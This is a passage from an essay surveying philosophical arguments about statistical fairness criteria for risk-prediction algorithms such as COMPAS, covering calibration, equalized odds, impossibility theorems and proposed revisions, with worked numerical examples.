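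Hedden argues more generally that the effect of an error on people depends on how the algorithm is used and on the state of society, so violating a given criterion does not always harm the same group, or any group. Even if harmful consequences count as unfair, then, they cannot make any of the criteria necessary for fairness in every case.

Hedden also thinks changing the algorithm is often the wrong remedy. If a city charges people to drive at rush hour, the charge may be hardest on poorer commuters. The city could exempt them, but he thinks it would do better to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep its predictions and change the thresholds for acting on them, or a government could reform criminal justice. He admits that an algorithm's designers often have no power to do any of this. They may then have good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm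 that is itself fair.

Lazar and Stone also want to keep predictions and decisions separate. A court often justifies a decision by pointing to a prediction, and that justification is circular if the prediction is good only because of the decision it supports. They also worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about a just society may bypass the democratic process. They propose testing a model at a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to decide.

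### Requirements that hold only in some settings

None of these objections shows that every fair algorithm must satisfy any of the criteria Hedden rejects. At most, they leave open that fairness requires one of them in some settings, such as when people who are flagged go to jail and the groups are races in an unequal society. That isn't enough for the argument that fair algorithms are impossible, which requires each criterion to be necessary wherever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

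Suppose fairness requires equal false positive rates when a flag leads to punishment, equal false negative rates when it leads to help, and calibration when someone relies on the score as a probability. A court that detains people, a charity that offers housing and a doctor who tells patients their risk of cancer might then each have only one requirement to meet, which the theorems would not rule out.

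Two requirements could still apply in the same setting. Fair detention might require flags to be equally reliable for each group and also require equal false positive rates. But these two requirements can be met together on their own, even when base rates differ. In the hypothetical counties of North and South, where 50 and 30 percent of defendants reoffend, a tool could produce the following results:

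| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 45 of 150 | 63 of 90 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 30 of 150 | 42 of 210 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 70% | 30% |

But the tool misses most of North's reoffenders. If fairness to potential victims also requires equal false negative rates, then all three requirements apply to one decision, and Chouldechova's theorem rules out meeting them all. That would be a real conflict between values, but it would depend on a moral claim about victims as well as the claims about judges and defendants.

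A county could create a similar problem by using the same ratings to detain people and to offer them job training. Detention might require equal false positive rates, and training equal false negative rates. If the judge also needed equally reliable flags, a single set of ratings could not meet all three requirements. The county could avoid this by using a different tool or cutoff for each purpose.

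People who defend requirements of this kind still have to say which setting calls for which criterion, and why. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) offers a framework that links each component of a group criterion to a part of the moral assessment, so that auditors can check whether the criterion's assumptions suit the context. Hedden's method still works against such proposals, but the counterexample has to come from the setting in question. If a criterion applies only where race, past injustice and jail are all involved, the coin case cannot refute it. Counterexamples from that setting are harder to find, because people rarely agree that a real algorithm for predicting crime is clearly fair.

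The argument from infra-marginality does carry over to race. A single threshold can produce unequal false positive rates, but anyone who objects to them has to explain what the court should have done differently. Long's reason for a higher threshold is that detention may do more damage in one community. That does not show that fairness requires equal false positive rates, because the right thresholds may still leave the error rates unequal.

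## Revised criteria that can be met together

Hedden responds to the impossibility theorems by discarding most of the criteria, but other philosophers have tried to rewrite them. Suppose a couple want to live within a mile of both their offices, which are ten miles apart. No home can meet both conditions, but if each of them only wants a short commute, a flat near a fast railway line might satisfy them both. Their wishes conflicted because of how they had stated them. If calibration and equalized odds can be rewritten in a similar way, that is evidence that the conflict lies in the formulas and not in our values.

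Any two criteria become compatible if someone weakens one of them enough, so the revised criteria have to preserve what people cared about. The couple could also remove the clash by agreeing that her commute may take three hours, but then she would have given up what she wanted. A failed attempt to revise the criteria is weak evidence that the values conflict, because someone may find a better version later.

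### Comparing matched people

In 2023 the philosopher Fabian Beigang proposed keeping the formulas and changing which people they compare. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) describe the proposal and test it on COMPAS in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*. The proposal borrows a method called matching, which researchers use when they cannot assign treatments at random. They pair treated people with similar untreated people, so that a difference in results is less likely to come from other differences between them. In Beigang's proposal, race takes the place of the treatment. Matched equalized odds requires equal error rates among members of the two groups who are alike in the relevant respects, and matched predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values among the same people.

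For example, suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of defendants with a long criminal record reoffend, as do 20 percent of those with a short one. Group A has 75 people with long records and 25 with short ones, and group B has the reverse. A tool flags everyone with a long record. To match the groups, we pair each person in group A with someone in group B who has the same kind of record, until no more pairs can be made. This leaves 25 people with long records and 25 with short ones in each group.

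| | A, everyone | B, everyone | A, matched | B, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50/100 | 30/100 | 20/50 | 20/50 |
| False positive rate | 30/50 (60%) | 10/70 (14%) | 10/30 (33%) | 10/30 (33%) |
| False negative rate | 5/50 (10%) | 15/30 (50%) | 5/20 (25%) | 5/20 (25%) |
| Positive predictive value | 45/75 (60%) | 15/25 (60%) | 15/25 (60%) | 15/25 (60%) |

Matching removes the difference in base rates, and the tool then satisfies both criteria. The matched criteria can still detect discrimination. If the tool also flagged everyone in A with a short record, 40 percent of the flags in matched A would be correct, compared with 60 percent in matched B, and the error rates would differ too.

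Honenberger and colleagues attribute to Beigang the stronger claim that, under perfect matching, a fair system passes both criteria and an unfair one fails both to the same extent. Equal base rates do not guarantee this. Suppose the tool flagged all 25 matched members of A with long records but only 10 of those in B, chosen at random. We should still expect 60 percent of the flags to be correct in both groups, but the false positive rate would be 33 percent in A and 13 percent in B. For an informative tool, the two criteria coincide only if predictive parity also covers people the tool does not flag.

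On the COMPAS data, matching reduced the conflict without removing it. Honenberger and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of Black and white defendants with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. Matching cut the sum of the gaps in the two error rates from 42 percentage points to 14, and the gap in positive predictive value from 5 points to just under 3. The remaining gaps might reflect unfairness, or differences that the matching missed. The matched sample was also unusual, because only a fifth of its defendants had more than one prior conviction, compared with about half of all defendants, and some records appeared in it up to seven times.

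The people left out also matter for the moral question. In the example, the tool mistakenly flags 30 people in group A, and the matching leaves out 20 of them because group B has too few people with long records to pair them with. Equalized odds was originally meant to ensure that a harmless person's risk of a mistaken flag did not depend on race. The matched version requires this only among people with similar records. If the matching covers everything the tool uses, and matched people reoffend at the same rate, any tool that ignores race will pass. Hedden could accept this requirement.

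Beigang gives the example of an algorithm that has a higher false positive rate for one ethnic group, but only because it is biased against young people and that group has more of them. Beigang considers the algorithm fair to the ethnic group. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, reply that it is unfair to the group even if the bias is about age, at least where the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society. Matching on age would remove the disparity from the comparison, but the young people in the group would still suffer from it.

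Matching also assumes that we can hold a person's record fixed while varying race. That is doubtful if, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, such traits are part of what race is. Even if they are wrong, two defendants with three arrests each may have behaved differently if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely. Whether matching succeeds as a revision of equalized odds therefore depends on what equalized odds was for. Someone who only wanted to know whether race itself made a difference can regard matching as a better test, but it leaves mostly unaddressed the objection that harmless people in one group are jailed more often.

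Fairness criteria based on what race causes can also create new conflicts. *Counterfactual fairness* requires, roughly, that a person would have received the same decision if their race had been different. Beigang (2023), in *Yet Another Impossibility Theorem in Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that in some realistic circumstances any algorithm that satisfies this criterion violates both equalized odds and predictive parity. He concludes that we must give up one of four plausible assumptions about fairness.

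Suppose race influences people's records, so a tool ignores records and uses only facts unrelated to race. It will then flag the same share of each group. This can conflict with equalized odds, because a tool with equal error rates that does better than guessing must flag a larger share of the group with the higher reoffending rate. Beigang's theorem concerns the ordinary criteria, so it does not refute the matched ones, but it does show that a causal criterion can add to the conflict instead of resolving it.

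### Equal chances for people who are equally risky

The philosopher David Grant, also writing in 2023, revised equalized odds. The standard version classifies people by what they later do, while Grant's classifies them by whether they qualify for favourable treatment at the time of the decision. If a court may detain only people with more than a 50 percent chance of reoffending, a defendant with a 30 percent chance qualifies for release, even if he later commits a crime. Under the revised criterion, the expected share of qualified people whom the procedure wrongly rejects must be the same in each group, and so must the expected share of unqualified people whom it wrongly accepts.

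This version avoids Hedden's coin case. If a coin biased 0.6 towards heads counts as a heads coin however it lands, Hedden's algorithm classifies all forty people correctly, so it has no errors to distribute. Infra-marginality also stops being a problem, because a court that knew everyone's true risk and applied one threshold would make no mistakes in Grant's sense, however far from the threshold people were.

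Criminal trials provide some support for the criterion. Grant draws on Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, who argue that innocent defendants should not face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent people facing comparable charges. Benefit decisions can raise the same concern. Suppose an agency pays people who are unable to work, and poor claimants have more trouble getting the medical records to prove it. If the agency accepts 90 percent of the better-off people who qualify but only 60 percent of the poor ones, the procedure seems unfair even if every decision follows from the evidence submitted. Grant thinks such judgements are especially strong when the group that suffers more is socially marginalized.

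He also explains why the evidence might mislead more often about some groups. Being marginalized tends to leave people with records that count against them, even if they qualify. He notes that, according to COMPAS's user manual, some risk factors reflect a person's "level of legitimate economic opportunity". This partly answers Long's argument that a defendant with the same record would get the same rating in another group. Even if the rating is the same, the record may be a worse guide to risk for people who had fewer opportunities.

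Coin cases can still be a problem for Grant's revised criterion. When every coin in room B has two heads or two tails and a dirty label, the criterion counts the algorithm's eight mistakes there as errors, so it distinguishes this version from Hedden's, which the standard criteria cannot do. But suppose nobody could have cleaned the labels and a lottery assigned people to the rooms. The algorithm still violates Grant's criterion, although it makes the best use of the available evidence and nobody has an obvious complaint about their room. Grant could restrict the criterion to groups such as races. He could also insist that a procedure can be unfair without anyone being able to tell, since he accepts that we cannot always know whether a procedure is fair in his sense.

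More importantly for the theorems, Grant's version still conflicts with calibration, as he acknowledges. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants all have identical records. In the first group, 60 people have an 80 percent risk of reoffending and 40 have a 20 percent risk. In the second, 40 have an 80 percent risk and 60 have a 20 percent risk. If the court knows nothing else about them, a calibrated tool must give everyone in the first group a score of 0.56 and everyone in the second 0.44. With a cutoff of 0.5, the court would detain the whole first group, including 40 low-risk people, and release the whole second group. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would satisfy Grant's criterion but not calibration, because the reoffending rate would be 56 percent in the first group and 44 percent in the second.

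Grant's revision keeps much of the original idea and arguably improves it, because a person's luck after the decision no longer affects whether the decision was a mistake. It gives up part of ProPublica's complaint, since a defendant with a 60 percent risk who would have stayed out of trouble can no longer say that the court misclassified him. But the revision does not make the criteria compatible. If Grant is right that fairness requires equal chances for equally qualified people, and calibration is also a requirement, then the best-known counterexample to equalized odds does not remove the conflict.

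Grant's criterion may refer to a kind of risk that people do not have. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, point out that we never know the objective chance that a person will reoffend, and they are unsure whether it makes sense to speak of one. Grant thinks several philosophical accounts of chance could support his criterion. But counting rearrests, as ProPublica did, is not enough to check whether an algorithm meets the criterion, because a rearrest does not reveal what the person's risk was.

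In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) divide arrestees into four types by how the judge's decision would affect their conduct, rather than by their later conduct itself. "Safe" people would commit no new crime whether detained or released, and "dangerous" people would commit one either way. "Preventable" people would commit one only if released, and "backlash" people only if detained. *Principal fairness* requires that, within each type, the judge detain the same share of people from every racial group.

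The distinction corrects a defect in the standard error rates, which count a detained person as a false positive even if detention prevented a crime. In a numerical example from Imai and Jiang, 100 of the people the judge detains in one group commit no new crime, so they look like false positives, but 70 of them would have committed one if released. The criterion also does not require estimating what would happen if someone's race changed, an intervention that Imai and Jiang note is hard to imagine.

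Principal fairness does not remove the older conflict. In the same example, the judge satisfies it by detaining 80 percent of dangerous people, 50 percent of both the preventable and backlash types, and 20 percent of safe people in each group. Equalized odds still fails, because 60 percent of the reoffenders in one group had been detained, compared with 50 percent in the other. Predictive parity also fails, because 60 percent of the people detained in one group commit a new crime, compared with 45 percent in the other. Imai and Jiang prove that principal fairness implies the standard criteria if the four types are equally common in both groups, an exception that resembles equal base rates.

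### Weaker versions of calibration

Nielsen and Stewart instead assume that fairness requires balance, which they call equalized odds, and ask how much of calibration can be kept with it. Their proposal, *Spanning*, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores that the algorithm gives to that group's members. If 25 percent of a group reoffend but everyone in it has a score above 0.25, the algorithm overestimates the group's overall rate of reoffending and violates Spanning.

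Calibration implies Spanning, because a calibrated group's average score equals its base rate and an average cannot lie outside the range of the scores. Spanning does not imply calibration, and it can be met together with balance. In Nielsen and Stewart's simplest example, one of the three people in the first group has the predicted trait, as do two of the three in the second. The algorithm gives a score of 2/3 to everyone with the trait and 1/3 to everyone without it. This satisfies balance, because people with the trait have the same average score in both groups, as do people without it. It also satisfies Spanning, because the base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 fall within the range of scores. Calibration fails, because everyone with a score of 2/3 has the trait, rather than two-thirds of them.

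Spanning also resembles calibration in that only a perfect algorithm can satisfy it for every possible way of dividing people into groups, including groups of one. A single person's base rate is either 0 or 1, and the person's score has to equal it. Nielsen and Stewart contrast this with a weaker form of calibration, sometimes called predictive equity, which requires only that each score correspond to the same rate of positives in every group, whatever that rate is. An algorithm could satisfy predictive equity for every grouping while giving every reoffender a score of 0 and everyone else a score of 1.

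Their example is unusual because the algorithm separates positives from negatives without a mistake. Suppose instead that a tool makes mistakes in the hypothetical counties of North and South, where 150 and 90 of 300 defendants reoffend. In each county, it gives a score of 0.8 to 70 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of other defendants, and 0.2 to the rest. The tool satisfies balance, and also Spanning, because both base rates lie between 0.2 and 0.8. But of the defendants with a score of 0.8, 70 percent reoffend in North (105 of 150) and only 50 percent in South (63 of 126). A judge who treated equal scores alike would then be applying the double standard that calibration was supposed to prevent.

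Nielsen and Stewart admit that Spanning is weak on its own. An algorithm can satisfy it by giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They reply that this would not guarantee balance, since nobody knows in advance who will turn out positive. But if we judge algorithms by their expected results, as Hedden does, an algorithm that gives everyone a score of 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin satisfies both Spanning and balance. Its expected average score is 0.5 for positives and negatives alike in every group, and in all but very small groups its scores almost certainly include both 0 and 1. This does not refute Nielsen and Stewart, who do not claim that the two criteria are enough for fairness, but it shows that Spanning retains little of the link between scores and evidence.

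*Base rate tracking*, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022, keeps more of it. The criterion requires that the difference between a group's average score and its base rate be the same for every group. In North and South, where the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, average scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would pass because each is 0.1 above the group's base rate, but averages of 0.6 and 0.3 would fail. The idea is that an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that they differ in the trait it predicts. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva considers this at least necessary for fairness and does not think the weaker form of calibration is sufficient.

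The weaker form of calibration might not be enough. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend. A tool gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.5. In the second group, it gives 0.9 to half the people, of whom 60 percent reoffend, and 0.6 to the other half, of whom 40 percent do. The tool satisfies the weaker form of calibration because the groups have no score in common. But it violates base rate tracking, because the average score is 0.5 in the first group and 0.75 in the second, even though their base rates are the same.

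The coin case doesn't count against base rate tracking, because calibration implies it and Hedden's algorithm is calibrated. Yet Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that it conflicts with balance too. Let *p* again be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its negatives and *y* the average score of its positives. The gap between average score and base rate is

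(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* − *p* = *x* − *p*(*x* + 1 − *y*)

Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the right side can be the same for both groups only if *x* + 1 − *y* is 0. Neither *x* nor 1 − *y* can be negative, so *x* must be 0 and *y* must be 1, which is perfect prediction. Under balance, the difference between the groups' average scores is (*y* − *x*) times the difference between their base rates. If *x* is 0.2 and *y* is 0.7, the average scores in North and South are 0.45 and 0.35, so they differ by only half of the real difference in risk.

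Stewart and colleagues also consider a version that requires the ratio of average score to base rate to be the same in each group. They state that it too is compatible with balance only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, but they omit the proof, and there is an exception. If every negative has a score of 0 and every positive a score of 0.7, the scores are balanced and the ratio is 0.7 whatever the group's base rate, although the scores are not perfect. The exception has little practical importance, because such a tool already separates positives from negatives without error.

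The theorem makes it harder to argue that the original conflict was only between balance and accuracy. One could suspect this because calibration requires scores to be accurate as well as to treat groups alike. Stewart and colleagues argue that their result may bear more directly on fairness, because base rate tracking is explicitly about treating groups equally. But the result shows a conflict in our values only if fairness requires both base rate tracking and balance. Grant denies that it requires base rate tracking, and Hedden denies that it requires balance.

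Another proposal keeps the criteria at full strength but applies them to different things. Stewart and colleagues mention that Reich and Vijaykumar would require calibration of the scores and equal error rates for the yes-or-no classifications based on them. A judge would then receive scores that mean the same for everyone, and harmless defendants in each group would face the same rate of mistaken detention. This preserves both ideas better than Spanning does. But equalizing the error rates usually takes a different cutoff for each group, so courts could treat two defendants with the same score differently. The proposal would then fail anyone who wanted calibrated scores so that courts would treat equal risks equally.

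### Fair equality of chances

Loi and colleagues propose a principle, *fair equality of chances*, that is meant to determine which criterion a decision has to satisfy, if any. They do not try to make a single decision satisfy both. The principle requires a prior view of what would justify people in ending up better or worse off. People who are equal in that respect must have the same expected benefit, whatever socially important group they belong to. Individuals may still have good or bad luck, as long as it does not systematically favour one of these groups. Because the principle applies only to groups such as races and sexes, the coin case does not refute it.

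Their first example is a city that gives cash to keep children in school. Suppose justice requires the money to go to all and only the children who would otherwise leave early. Then the fact that a child would leave justifies giving that child the money, and the benefit is the city's decision to pay. Requiring equal expected benefit for equally entitled children is therefore the same as requiring equalized odds.

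Under this principle, the side effects are acceptable. If 50 of 100 Black children and 30 of 100 white children would leave school without the money, and the city pays 70 percent of those children and 20 percent of the others in each group, then 78 percent of the Black recipients needed the money, compared with 60 percent of the white recipients. Loi and colleagues admit that this difference is somewhat counterintuitive, but they think the same is true of every violation of either criterion.

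To get the other criterion, they exchange the roles of decision and outcome. A company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car but advises some of them not to, because they are too likely to have a fatal crash. Suppose that people advised to race have a claim to survive, while those who ignored a warning do not have a comparable claim. The company's advice now justifies a difference between people, and survival is the benefit. The principle then requires drivers who received the same advice to have the same chance of survival in every group. This is predictive parity, extended to negative as well as positive predictions.

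If this is right, the two criteria depend on different views of what justice requires in a particular case, so they need not both apply to the same decision. The school example captures the idea behind equalized odds fairly well, but the racing example is less convincing. It relies on a theory of justice that Loi and colleagues call ad hoc and not fully plausible, and it has little to do with why people wanted predictive parity for COMPAS. Northpointe's defenders thought a rating should be equally good evidence for everyone, not that a high rating made anyone deserve to be rearrested. Loi and colleagues also accept that their principle may require neither criterion in most cases.

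When applied to pretrial detention, the principle makes the COMPAS dispute depend on the older moral question of what justifies detaining someone. If detention is justified because the person would reoffend, people who would not reoffend must have equal chances of release, and fairness requires equalized odds. If it is justified by the person's present risk of reoffending, people with the same risk must have equal chances of release, and a single threshold applied to accurate risk estimates is fair even if it produces unequal error rates. The conflict remains only for someone who thinks both risk and later conduct matter, and the principle does not determine how to weigh them.

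## Whether any statistical criterion is required, and what conflict remains if none is

Calibration within groups is the only one of the eleven criteria that the coin case does not rule out as a requirement of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* acknowledges that being compatible with one example is not a positive argument for it. If some other fair algorithm violates calibration, none of the eleven is a requirement of fairness, and the theorems do not show that requirements of fairness conflict.

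Hedden's own argument for calibration is brief. If the same score indicates a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge needs to know a defendant's race to interpret it. To Hedden, this seems to amount to "treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership." He adds in a footnote that fairness may support only the weaker form of calibration, because the stronger form also requires the rate of positives to match the score, which is a demand for accuracy.

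*Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart 2022) points out that accuracy may be part of fairness too. Suppose that in every racial group, only half the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend. Nobody is worse off than someone of another race with the same score, but the score is too high for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such complaints non-comparative and leaves open whether they are about fairness.

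### What a calibrated score means

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the claim, often made on both sides of the debate, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for one way of dividing people up can be badly miscalibrated for another.

Her main example concerns people with a score of 8 out of 10, divided into eight groups of equal size. The table gives the share of each group that has the predicted trait.

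| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80 percent for Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. One of the people with an 8 is Emily, a white woman aged 20. Her chance of having the trait is 80 percent if we think of her as white, 67.5 percent if we think of her as a woman, and 70 percent if we consider her race, sex and age together. Philosophers call this choice of group the *reference class problem*, and they have not agreed on a solution.

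Calibrating a tool for more groups reduces the problem but can't remove it. If a tool gives ten people a score of 0.8 and eight of them reoffend, the score is calibrated for the ten but not for the group made up of the two who don't reoffend. Only a perfect tool is calibrated for every possible group. Stewart proves this and shows that allowing a margin of error does not help much. If every score has to be within 5 percentage points of the actual reoffending rate in every group, every reoffender must score at least 0.95 and everyone else at most 0.05.

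A tool can also be calibrated by race and by sex but not for Black women. In Stewart's example of six people, half of those with a score of 0.5 have the trait, whether we look at Black people, white people, men or women. But of the two Black people with that score, the man has the trait and the woman does not.

Equalized odds has the same problem. Stewart shows that it can hold for every way of dividing people into groups only if everyone with the same outcome has the same score. The tool must therefore either sort people perfectly by outcome or give them all the same score. Hu similarly objects to base rate tracking because a group's base rate may not be the right guide to any particular member's risk.

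A defender of calibration could reply that a tool needs to be calibrated only for socially important groups, such as races. Hu answers that this reassures people only about the average member of their group, which is "cold comfort" to an individual. A better reply is that if a score is calibrated by race, a judge who knows only the score has no reason to change her estimate when she learns the defendant's race. That gives some protection against judges who would otherwise take race into account. But judges normally also know a defendant's age and sex, and in Hu's example the protection disappears once they do. Among 20-year-old men with a score of 8, all the Black men have the trait, compared with 90 percent of the white men.

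Hu's argument weakens the usual reason for requiring calibration, but it isn't a counterexample, because she does not describe a fair algorithm that is uncalibrated. She also allows that calibration might have some other justification.

### Can an uncalibrated algorithm be fair?

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a counterexample in ordinary hiring. In the example, past discrimination has left men more likely than women to be qualified for a job. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and an interview passes 80 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people of either sex. Then 86 percent of the men who pass are qualified, compared with 73 percent of the women.

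A pass is therefore weaker evidence for a woman than for a man. To make it equally strong, the employer would have to give women a harder interview or men an easier one. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no fairness-based reason to do either. Researchers who test employers for bias by sending identical applications under male and female names seem to agree, since they look for employers who treat the two differently.

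He concludes that three claims cannot all be true:

1. A lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. A lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

He is confident that our views about algorithms should match our views about hiring, but less sure which claim to give up. He leans towards allowing uncalibrated scores in some cases where base rates differ, but he doesn't claim that equal error rates are the right standard instead.

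Someone who wants to keep calibration can reject the second claim, because a risk score, unlike a pass in an interview, is meant as a probability. If a recruitment agency told its clients that everyone who passed had an 80 percent chance of being qualified, it would undervalue the men and overvalue the women. This is a good reason for a court to want calibrated scores. But it may only be a reason to label risks correctly, and Lippert-Rasmussen could still ask why a mistaken label is unfair in court when unequally reliable passes are not unfair in interviews.

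Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, think that whether fairness requires calibration depends on who is harmed. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which requires that a practice leave a group worse off, unless the decision-maker is hostile to the group or considers it inferior. They describe one case in which an uncalibrated score discriminates and another in which it does not.

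In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy each film. Its scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Watching an enjoyable film is worth 1 to either of them, watching a bad one −1 and skipping it 0, so they should watch a film if they have a better than even chance of enjoying it. If all chances from 0 to 1 are equally common, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per film scored. If Bob's scores are always 0.2 too high, he will also watch films that he has only a 30 to 50 percent chance of enjoying, and his average will fall to 0.21.

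Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Men might wrongly choose films they had a 10 percent chance of enjoying, while women wrongly chose films they had a 40 percent chance of enjoying. Men would then lose an average of 0.8 per mistake, and women only 0.2. This is a persuasive case for calibration in settings where people rely on scores to make decisions for themselves.

In the second case, a judge decides on parole using ratings of high or low risk. Men and women have different base rates but the same error rates, so a high rating is not equally reliable for both. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, which is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. They conclude that men and women suffer equally on average and that the ratings do not discriminate.

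But that is true only among people who would not reoffend. If 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women would reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 20 percent of the remaining men and women in prison, then 10 of every 100 men and 14 of every 100 women are wrongly kept in prison. Loi and Heitz would have to explain why we should compare only the non-reoffenders, since ProPublica and its critics disagreed about whether to do that. Their judge's ratings could also come from applying a different cutoff for each sex to perfectly calibrated scores. The ratings would then violate predictive parity, which Hedden already rejects, but the scores would still be calibrated.

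Fleisher gives two more counterexamples in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. In the first, a city wants to remove lead paint from homes, and Black homeowners are more likely to have it. Missing a house could poison a child, while treating a house unnecessarily costs little, so the city's system gives every house the top score of 10. A 10 then goes with a higher chance of lead for Black homeowners than for white ones, but nobody has been treated unfairly. In the second, a college raises Black applicants' scores to redress past injustice. Black applicants with a score of 7 are then less likely to graduate than white applicants with a 7, and Fleisher considers this fair as well.

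Hedden could reply that neither of these scores is a prediction. The 10 is an instruction to treat the house. The college could keep its best estimate of each applicant's chance of graduating and get the same effect by setting a lower threshold for Black applicants. The examples are a bigger problem for anyone who requires every number that guides a decision to be calibrated.

Benjamin Eva's counterexample does involve predictions. An insurer assigns a 5 percent risk of an accident to drivers with good credit and a 10 percent risk to drivers with bad credit. The true risks for old drivers are 2.5 and 5 percent, and the true risk for young drivers is 3.75 percent whatever their credit. Both scores are too high for everyone, but the 5 percent score overstates the risk more for the old and the 10 percent score more for the young. Eva thinks the insurer is fair to both age groups because these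 differences cancel out. Hu is not convinced, because credit is irrelevant to how safely the young people in the example drive. A young driver with bad credit would pay for twice the risk of a young driver with good credit, for no reason. A counterexample requires a clearly fair algorithm, and it is hard to call this one clearly fair.

Redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to people in Black neighbourhoods, raises a different kind of objection, an objection only to the idea that calibration is *enough* for fairness. In an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, which Eva also uses, a bank bases its credit scores on postcodes alone. Suppose 5 percent of borrowers default in one area and 20 percent in another, with no difference between the races within either area, and most Black applicants live in the second. Scores of 0.05 for everyone in the first area and 0.2 for everyone in the second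 are calibrated by race. But if the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.1, it will turn away a Black applicant with a high income and a spotless credit record because of where she lives.

The bank could have looked at her income but chose not to. Hedden can agree that this is unfair, since he thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. Fairness may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership and anything that stands in for it.

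### Criteria as evidence of unfairness

If no criterion on the list is strictly required, we should still be able to explain why so many people have found the criteria relevant. Fleisher's explanation is that violating a criterion is evidence of unfairness and satisfying it is evidence of fairness. The strength of the evidence depends on what else we know. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a guilty person might have worn gloves and an innocent one might have been framed. Similarly, unequal error rates can be a good reason to suspect an algorithm of being unfair, even though some fair algorithms have them.

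On this view, the criteria can conflict without any contradiction in fairness itself. If Lisa's coat is on the rack, she is probably in the office, but if a reliable colleague says she has gone out for the day, she probably isn't. These two pieces of evidence can conflict without making the idea of being in the office inconsistent.

An auditor could combine two fairness criteria in a similar way. Suppose she initially thinks a tool is as likely to be fair as unfair. She knows from past audits that 90 percent of fair tools are calibrated, compared with 60 percent of unfair ones. She also knows that 30 percent of fair tools have a large gap in false positive rates, compared with 60 percent of unfair ones. This tool is calibrated and has a large gap. If we treat the two findings as independent, the first multiplies the odds that the tool is fair by 1.5 and the second halves them, so she should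 be about 43 percent confident that it is fair. She is still uncertain, but only about whether the tool is fair, and that question has one answer.

The theorems affect how much weight such findings deserve. Fleisher imagines a credit score that people use to judge whether they can afford a loan. He would expect a fair score of this kind to be calibrated and therefore, if base rates differ, to have unequal false positive rates. Finding unequal rates is then no evidence that the score is unfair.

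Fleisher judges COMPAS differently. He thinks the gap in false positives outweighs the evidence from calibration, because it concerns who is needlessly imprisoned. Base rates differed in Broward too, so any calibrated tool was likely to produce a gap. The gap still matters to Fleisher because he is asking whether the whole system is fair, including the police and the courts. He attributes the difference in rearrest rates to unjust social conditions, such as unequal economic opportunities and biased arrests. The gap can be evidence of that injustice even if we learn little about the tool from it. Fleisher doubts that we should separate the fairness of the tool from the fairness of the system. Anyone who does separate them, as Hedden does, can treat calibration as evidence in the tool's favour and still take the gap as evidence of injustice in the society that uses it.

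If the criteria are only evidence of unfairness, forcing an algorithm to satisfy one of them may achieve nothing. A court could equalize false positive rates by giving more white defendants high risk ratings, which would not get any Black defendants out of jail. Fleisher compares this to sticking your head in the sand, which changes your evidence about danger without making you safer.

Fleisher also argues against the view that each criterion is a strict requirement in some settings. Loi and colleagues thought fairness required equalized odds when a city gives cash to keep children in school. Fleisher keeps the setting but adds that the city deliberately directs extra money to Black children to redress past wrongs. Error rates will then differ, but he considers the programme fair. He recognises that people who think affirmative action is unfair will not accept the example. He also objects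 to a weaker view, on which each violation makes an algorithm a little less fair, and this objection does not depend on affirmative action. He argues that a fair process and an unfair one can produce the same figures, as they did with the clean and dirty coin labels, so the figures can't be what makes a process unfair.

### Whether the decision-maker cares equally

A criterion is easier to use as evidence if we know what kind of unfairness it might reveal. Hellman's ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is meant to show how a decision-maker weighs two kinds of mistake. According to Loi and Heitz, she thinks the error rates matter when a difference between groups implies that wrongly punishing someone, compared with wrongly letting someone go, is more serious for one group than for another. A court that tolerated many mistaken detentions of Black defendants to avoid a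 few mistaken releases, but did the reverse for white defendants, would treat the liberty of Black defendants as less important.

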